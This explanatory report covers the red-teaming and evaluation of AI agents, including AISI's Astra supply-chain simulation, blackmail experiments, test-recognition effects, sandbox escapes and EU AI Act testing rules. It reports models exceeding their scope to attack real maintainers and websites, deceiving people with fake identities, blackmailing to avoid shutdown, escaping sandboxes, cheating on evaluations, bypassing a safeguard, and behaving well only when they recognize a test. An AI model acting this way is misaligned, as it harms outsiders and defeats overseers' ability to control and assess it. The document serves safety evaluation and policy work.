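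Testers can estimate how much they have missed with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Sort *N* successful attacks into types, and let *f₁* be the number of types that occur exactly once. The chance that the next successful attack will be of a type not yet seen is then roughly

*f₁* / *N*

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that authorize payments, recorded ten successful single-message attacks in one part of the test. Five were false claims of authority, two were of a second type, and the other three were each the only example of their type. These three in ten give an estimate that about 30% of future successes would be of a new type. The reasoning is that if one of the ten attacks were set aside at random, its type would be missing from the other nine only if it was the sole example, which is true of three in ten. With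 so few successes the estimate is rough, and one more or one fewer of these single cases would move it by about ten percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the successes are independent draws from the same mix of attacks that the agent will face later. That assumption fails for the longer conversations in the same test. Successes by type were 112, 13, 3, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 2/130, or 1.5%, and suggests that the test found nearly everything. But all 112 successes of the most common type used one technique and came from one cluster of sessions. If that cluster counts as a single discovery, the estimate is 3/19, or 16%. Public contests have the same problem, since participants copy what works. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and in four of them a single participant had written every attack.

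The result also depends on what counts as a type. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort attack strategies into nearly a thousand clusters, then reduced these to 27. With 27 broad types and thousands of successes, few types would occur only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. If every new wording counted as its own type, the estimate could approach 100%. Testers should define the types before they count, preferably by the weakness an attack exploits, since that is what a developer has to repair.

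Even a careful estimate of how common the unseen types are doesn't measure how much damage they would do. A type that accounts for 1% of successes might be the one that gets the agent to run a malicious script. The estimate also stops being valid once the developer blocks the known types, because attackers then have an incentive to look for the others.

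## Realism and containment in tests of agents' own conduct

An agent can do serious harm even when no attacker has used a prompt injection to turn it against its user, because the harm would help it finish its task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking exercise when the agents attacked real people on the internet. AISI then built a simulation to find out how readily models do this, and published the first results in September.

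### The Astra simulation

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave the OpenAI model capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to read hidden text. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. Each exercise was very hard, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. A model that ran out of permitted options could therefore look for a way in through outsiders, typically the maintainers of free software that the target appeared to use. A supply-chain attack corrupts software to reach the people who install it.

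The exercises used no real machines. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, simulated the output of Astra's commands and could go back and correct itself when Astra detected a mistake. An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios, and Souly and colleagues ran each one five times with a limit of 200 turns. Most runs started from a summary of earlier failed work, like those agents write for themselves during long tasks. The summaries included suggested next steps but never a supply-chain attack, and the testers checked by hand and with automated graders that the prompts didn't encourage one. They also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that would probably have blocked much of this activity.

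GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An attack counted as complete if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project. Before doing so, the model sometimes created fake identities to deceive the maintainers. Some runs ran out of turns partway through an attack, so longer runs would probably have given higher rates. GPT-5.5 faced fewer of the scenarios than the other two models.

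To check whether the instructions had been too vague, the testers ran a control in which they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early trials. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Ambiguity therefore explains most, but not all, of the attacks in these scenarios. Four attacks in 49 runs is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the rate is even less certain because runs of the same scenario resemble each other.

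In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply was always to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. Such replies are standard in tests of agents that work alone. A version in which somebody answers no would show how many of these attacks a supervisor could have prevented.

### From a rate in the test to a rate in use

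The 29.2% describes what Astra does once it is in one of AISI's scenarios. How often an attack gets through in ordinary use also depends on how often agents end up in such situations and how often the safeguards fail:

*P*(attack gets through) = *P*(situation) × *P*(attack | situation) × *P*(safeguards miss it)

The simulation measures only the middle term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent task in 100,000 resembles these scenarios and that the safeguards miss 5% of attacks. A company whose agents do 100 million tasks a year would then have about 15 attacks get through, or 150 if such situations were ten times as common. The institute doesn't estimate how common these situations are or how many attacks the safeguards miss, so its result can't support a claim about how often Astra attacks anyone in deployment.

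OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but AISI found it more likely to attack outsiders. The formula also helps explain how both findings can be true, since a model can break fewer rules on average and still behave worse in one rare kind of situation.

### The charge that the scenarios are contrived

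Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known target of this criticism. It gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Instructions against such behavior reduced but did not eliminate it.

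Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited the model's other options and that putting the two facts so close together might have suggested the blackmail. It knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared the wider research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were too quick to describe behavior in terms of human motives. On this view, a model given a secret and a deadline may just be continuing a familiar story.

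Defenders of such tests reply that testers have to provoke rare, severe conduct to see it. With the invented numbers above, Astra would attempt an attack in about three of every million ordinary tasks, so testers would need to sample about a million for a 95% chance of seeing one. This is a good reason to build tempting scenarios, but such scenarios support only claims about what a model can do and under which conditions. A blackmail rate of 96% mostly measures how well the scenario's writers removed the model's other options.

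The charge is weaker against the Astra simulation because models had already done the same thing without anyone writing a plot. In the July tests, ten of 122 runs included unauthorized actions against real people or organizations: nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports running the simulation on eight models. Mythos 5 completed an attack in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The simulation ranks the two models in the same order as the July tests, but its rates are much higher, even though it counts only complete attacks. The comparison is rough because later agents in the July tests reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

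### Models that recognize a test

If a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because nobody real would get hurt, and the test then overstates the danger. If it instead concludes that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave well for that reason, and the test understates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues call the first conclusion simulation awareness and the second evaluation awareness.

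In 2025, researchers already had evidence that models can recognize tests and that doing so affects their behavior. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, while people scored 0.92. In one of Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. That difference is only a correlation, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a more direct check. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often.

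Most testers look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning or ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as one 45% of the time. Asking may itself make the model suspicious, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two. OpenAI also tracks "verbalized metagaming" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it.

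The results for all eight models show how hard it is to interpret a low rate:

| Model | Runs with a complete attack | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
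| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no practical way to succeed, so its clean result may reflect a lack of skill. A more capable model with the same tendencies could behave worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% figure is probably too low.

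Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 gave better reasons for stopping, but Anthropic's newer models also recognized the exercise as an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models became safer or better at spotting tests. In Kaur's terms, recognition lowers *q₁*, the chance of exposing an unsafe system. For example, a campaign might expose 90% of unsafe systems when they don't recognize it and raise a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. If unsafe models recognize it nine times in ten and then behave, it exposes only 9% of them. Unsafe systems then pass about as often as safe ones, so a clean result is uninformative. Repeating the campaign wouldn't help if the same model recognizes it every time.

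Simulation awareness may have raised Astra's attack rate. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. However, a model's stated belief is a poor guide to what caused its behavior. Astra once called a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. Mythos 5 often argued that a real maintainer must be part of the exercise because he used AI coding tools, even though many real programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the bad arguments always supported carrying on. They advise testers to treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model claims that nothing around it is real.

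Testers may also reveal their identity to the agent. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organization by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much could also work out that it is in a test. The same month, the institute described methods for studying how an agent's surroundings lead it to act against its user's intentions. In such work, testers can keep the task fixed and change one detail at a time, as with the scope sentence added for Astra.

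### Tests built from real usage

Starting from a real incident can make a test harder to recognize. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript of the July attack, stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also inserted up to 16 statements into its summary of earlier work, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

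Given about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements, and in 3 of 25 runs when the testers added a section telling it not to. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, in answer to a separate question, that attacking would cause real harm. A safety test that only asks a model what would be wrong would therefore have missed most of this behavior.

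A single incident supplies only one situation. To cover ordinary work, OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write it. Agents are harder to test this way because a new model soon does something the old one didn't, and the testers then have to invent the consequences. OpenAI has since simulated deployment using its staff's work with its coding agent, Codex. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. Models would therefore sometimes suspect a simulation even in a perfect copy of real work, and testers could use such a figure as a target. Astra's 89% is far above it, although the measures differ.

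Large samples of ordinary-looking tasks can also reveal misconduct that no one thought to write a scenario for. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that raised 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged task, Astra altered a deployment script to get around a safeguard. But if a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of this size has a 58% chance of missing it. Testers therefore still need constructed scenarios for rare failures, though samples of real work can show how common everyday failures are.

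### Tests that reached real organizations

The most realistic test would let an agent use the real internet, where it could harm people who had not agreed to take part. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox instead, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behavior. In 2026, several sandboxes turned out to be less isolated than their builders thought, and AISI had deliberately left one sandbox open.

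In July, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express reported OpenAI's early account, in which the agents exploited vulnerabilities in their test environment and retrieved answers to the test from the platform. On that account, the test had two design flaws. Its isolation had gaps, and any agent that got through them could reach the answers.

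Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems. It attributed them to misconfigured environments run by a third party. A similar error affected OpenAI's tests at Irregular, a security company. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that the models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website, which OpenAI says the model mistook for part of the simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the site had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Testers could have prevented that confusion by checking beforehand whether the name was already in use.

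AISI's own incident involved no escape. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and show their full ability. The institute did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this instruction necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable without exceeding its scope. The most serious attack failed only because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the unauthorized activity began.

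Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. The institute partly agrees, saying that its design choices enabled the behavior and that it was too slow to reconsider them as models improved. A week before discovering the incident, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which was already a reason not to rely on agents to follow the rules.

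In August, AISI announced that it was adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber exercises and would require testers to justify any internet access. It was also introducing checks that the intended route can solve the task, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. On October 1, it reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

These controls make tests safer but less like the outside world. AISI's newest exercise, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with no real users and no security staff, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI ran it without internet access, but a configuration error still let the models start with more access to internal systems than intended, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This time, the extra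 access led only to other parts of the simulation.

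## Who tests, with what access, and under which rules

After AI agents attacked real organizations during tests in the summer of 2026, the European Commission asked leading developers how they use outside experts to test their models. It could demand answers because the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. But the law leaves most of the test design to the developers, and the Commission has only begun to check what they do.

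### What the AI Act and its Code require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce the risks. "Systemic risk" means that a model's advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, and the law presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 doesn't specify who should attack the model, with what access or for how long.

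Those details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has met its obligations.

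| Subject | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Skill | Testers combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Typical qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. |
| Time | Testers get enough time to design, run and analyze the tests. For most risks, 20 business days is appropriate. |
| Access | Where appropriate, testers see the model's internal activations, gradients, raw output scores and written reasoning, and can use the version with the fewest safeguards. |
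| Independence | Outside evaluators test the model in addition to the developer's own team, with two exceptions. |
| Reporting | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally gets a full report by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. |

The most useful requirements concern how testers attack the model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test the safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and the more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. A developer who took these requirements seriously would have to write a threat model and find testers who could play the attacker.

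For model theft, the Code requires developers to plan for groups comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It doesn't describe an equivalent attacker for jailbreaks, so each company decides how much skill, time and money its safeguards have to withstand.

The two exceptions to outside testing also leave room for judgment. A developer may skip it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on short capability benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The last condition is weak because it covers only known differences,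 and a developer who hasn't had outsiders attack the new model's safeguards is less likely to know of one. The reference model may also have gone on the market before the Code existed, without any of the testing the Code describes.

### A margin for uncertainty

The Code requires developers to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This margin is an allowance for uncertainty, because the model may become more capable after the tests, the testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, or attackers may find a way around the safeguards. It is not the gap between the effort a system withstands and the effort an attacker can spend.

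Suppose a developer decides that its safeguards must withstand a novice for 40 hours, and its red team needs 60 hours to break them. By that measurement, the safeguards pass by 20 hours. But if the company's earlier red teams took up to twice as long as the best outside attackers, the developer should allow for this by counting the 60 hours as 30, which leaves the safeguards 10 hours short.

A developer who wants to make a claim about attackers needs both a measured gap and an allowance. The allowance has to be applied to a measured gap, and without an allowance the developer is assuming that its red team was as good as anyone who will ever attack the system. Clymer and colleagues made the same kind of allowance when they had experts choose cautious values for their uplift model.

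The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't require a number for it, and developers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". Developers also define their risk levels mainly by what the model can do, so a company could create a margin by adding safeguards well before its model reaches a dangerous level of capability, without measuring how long those safeguards hold.

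Developers have to tell the AI Office what safety margin they used and under what foreseeable conditions their argument would no longer hold. This could be the most valuable part of the report. For example, a company might write that its argument fails if a novice can copy a published universal jailbreak. If someone publishes one, the company has to update its report.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Its powers include requesting technical documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrections and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people to its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 people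 in the AI safety unit alone.

On August 29, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned independent external evaluations. On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since.

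Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, honest reporting by developers won't be enough, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

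KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the two companies' replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings in December or January. At the time, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had fined nobody, although a violation can cost a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also hadn't publicly judged whether any company's red-teaming was good enough, so developers still don't know how strictly it will read the Code.

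Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act's text supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, but Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that stem from development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could act after a model escapes, but not against a badly isolated test that happened to harm nobody.

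The Commission also needs access to the models to check developers' results. Earlier in 2026, it depended on companies to offer that access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI volunteered a cybersecurity model while talks with Anthropic about Mythos moved more slowly, and that only the UK AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly. By September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer provides insufficient information.

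### Annual audits and voluntary promises

In the United States, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its products, which may change several times between audits. Under the EU's Code, developers report on a new model before release and generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

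In September 2026, AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord with the White House, and developers pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A company that breaks either commitment may damage its reputation, but it doesn't face a fine of 3% of its turnover.

Embedded evaluators could still catch selective reporting, which reports and audits handle badly. Suppose a company runs five red-team campaigns, each with an even chance of breaking its system. There is a 97% chance that at least one will find nothing, and the company could publish only that one. Readers of the report can't detect this, but an embedded evaluator could see all five campaigns. The evaluator could also notice if a team narrowed the list of requests or stopped a test early.

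Embedded evaluators share an office with the people they assess and may become reluctant to embarrass them, and a host bound only by a pledge can end the arrangement. These evaluators would be more credible with a fixed term, a salary paid by someone else and a right to publish that the host can't withdraw.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

Business Standard reported that, as of November 2026, much of the testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models. Signatories of the Code who bring in outside evaluators choose them and explain the choice to the AI Office. Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and can reach their conclusions freely.

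This definition doesn't mention fees, although a fee is the most obvious source of dependence. A testing firm can afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its income, but it might not survive an unfavorable report on one that provides 60%. Someone applying the Code would have to decide, for example, whether Gray Swan is independent of its customer OpenAI.

A regulator could collect the fees from developers and assign testers from an approved list, so that a tester wouldn't lose its next contract over a harsh report. The regulator would also have to make sure the testers were good at breaking models, since skill matters as much as independence. An easier first step would be to require testers to disclose what share of their income comes from the developer.

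Government testers avoid the problem of fees but may still depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. Either company could presumably decline the next test, which gives the institute some reason to stay on good terms with both.

### What black-box access misses

Testers with black-box access can send prompts and read answers, as a customer would. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to examine a model's inner workings, retrain it, and see information about how the developer built and tested it.

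Some tests require more than the ability to send prompts. Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of a model to estimate its rate of very rare harmful answers, and Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal representations of being tested. Access to training data also helps testers. Searching it for the 100 public prompts is the quickest way to find out whether System A refused them because its developer had trained it on them.

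The Code's list of access covers most of this, but only "as appropriate", and developers have reasons to read that phrase narrowly. A tester who learns exactly where a filter is weak could help attackers, by accident or on purpose. A version without safeguards may give hazardous details to anyone who uses it. Each extra person with access to an unreleased model makes a leak or theft more likely. The Code notes that deeper access can endanger the model's security, and it requires outside evaluators to have their own security procedures.

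These are good reasons to control where and how testers work, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether. For models already on the market, the Code lets a developer give outsiders access on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. Some companies also let outsiders test systems other than their models. In July 2026, the UK institute described how its red team attacks monitors that leading AI companies use internally and that customers can't access.

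More access doesn't make a test more realistic. A tester who uses gradients may break a system that no customer could, and a customer might find a weakness in the surrounding software that a tester working on the bare model never sees. Testers should report results at both levels of access, as Nasr and colleagues did when they attacked MELON with and without knowledge of its design.

### Publishing flaws and protecting the people who find them

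Outside testers also need to know whether a company can sue them, ban their accounts or stop them from publishing. Under the Code, developers give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market and promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against them for testing or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings to make threats. Developers also can't train models on evaluators' prompts without permission, which would remove one of the main worries of people who run public rankings with secret test items.

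Developers can delay publication for up to 30 business days (about six weeks) after they learn of a finding. That should usually be enough, since Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability within ten days. But developers may delay longer if publication would materially increase the risk, and for a universal jailbreak that works on weapons questions, a company can nearly always argue that it would. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the method and publish the rest. The number of testers, the hours they spent and the number of breaks don't help an attacker much, and readers need them to judge the result.

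This protection appears to cover only evaluators whom a developer gives access. A student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account may have no such promise, and Anthropic's bounty participants can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company fixes it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes broader rules, with a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared channel that sends each report to every affected developer. The shared channel would help most with techniques that work on many companies' models, since a researcher may otherwise have to contact each company separately.

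Software security has had similar arrangements for decades, and in September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre examined how far they could help with AI safeguards. A software patch often closes a hole completely, but a retrained filter may recognize the reported jailbreak and still miss a variation on it. Developers should therefore test a fix with new variations, and ideally let the person who found the flaw try again. In October 2026, the institute set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for leading AI developers and how it plans to develop them with industry, though it has no power to impose them.

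The Code has separate deadlines for serious incidents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model disrupted critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm isn't a serious incident, but it might count as a near miss. A near miss can require the developer to update its report. The AI Office will probably hear about most such jailbreaks late, if at all, unless researchers can report them safely.

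### Which rules a theatrical test could meet

A developer that ran nothing but the 100 fixed prompts that Systems A and B both passed could still meet a surprising number of requirements:

| Requirement | Could the 100 prompts meet it? |
|---|---|
| Conduct and document adversarial testing | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Use qualified testers | Yes, if people with the right degrees run them |
| Allow 20 business days | Yes, if the team spends that long on preparation and analysis |
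| Involve an independent evaluator | Yes, if an outsider runs the same prompts |
| Give the AI Office five random samples | Yes, since all five would be refusals |
| Match the skill of likely attackers | No, unless those attackers would only copy old prompts |
| Test safeguards under pressure with state-of-the-art methods | No, if the AI Office expects adaptive attacks |

The first five rows concern how the developer organized the test, and an official can check them from documents. Only the last two concern whether the test could have found a problem, and checking them requires knowing what a good attack looks like. Understaffed regulators will be tempted to rely on the first five. Article 55's call for "standardised protocols" adds to this danger, because the easiest test to standardize is a fixed list of prompts.

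Five samples from a test could contain no successful attacks even if the test found some. If 1% of attacks succeed, five random samples contain no success 95% of the time. At a 10% success rate, they contain none 59% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at the 1% rate.

It could also ask for the kind of control Kaur describes. The Code mentions rerunning a test with weaker safeguards as one way to show the results are valid, but doesn't require it. If an older version of the product with a known jailbreak also refused all 100 prompts, the AI Office would have good reason to reject the test.
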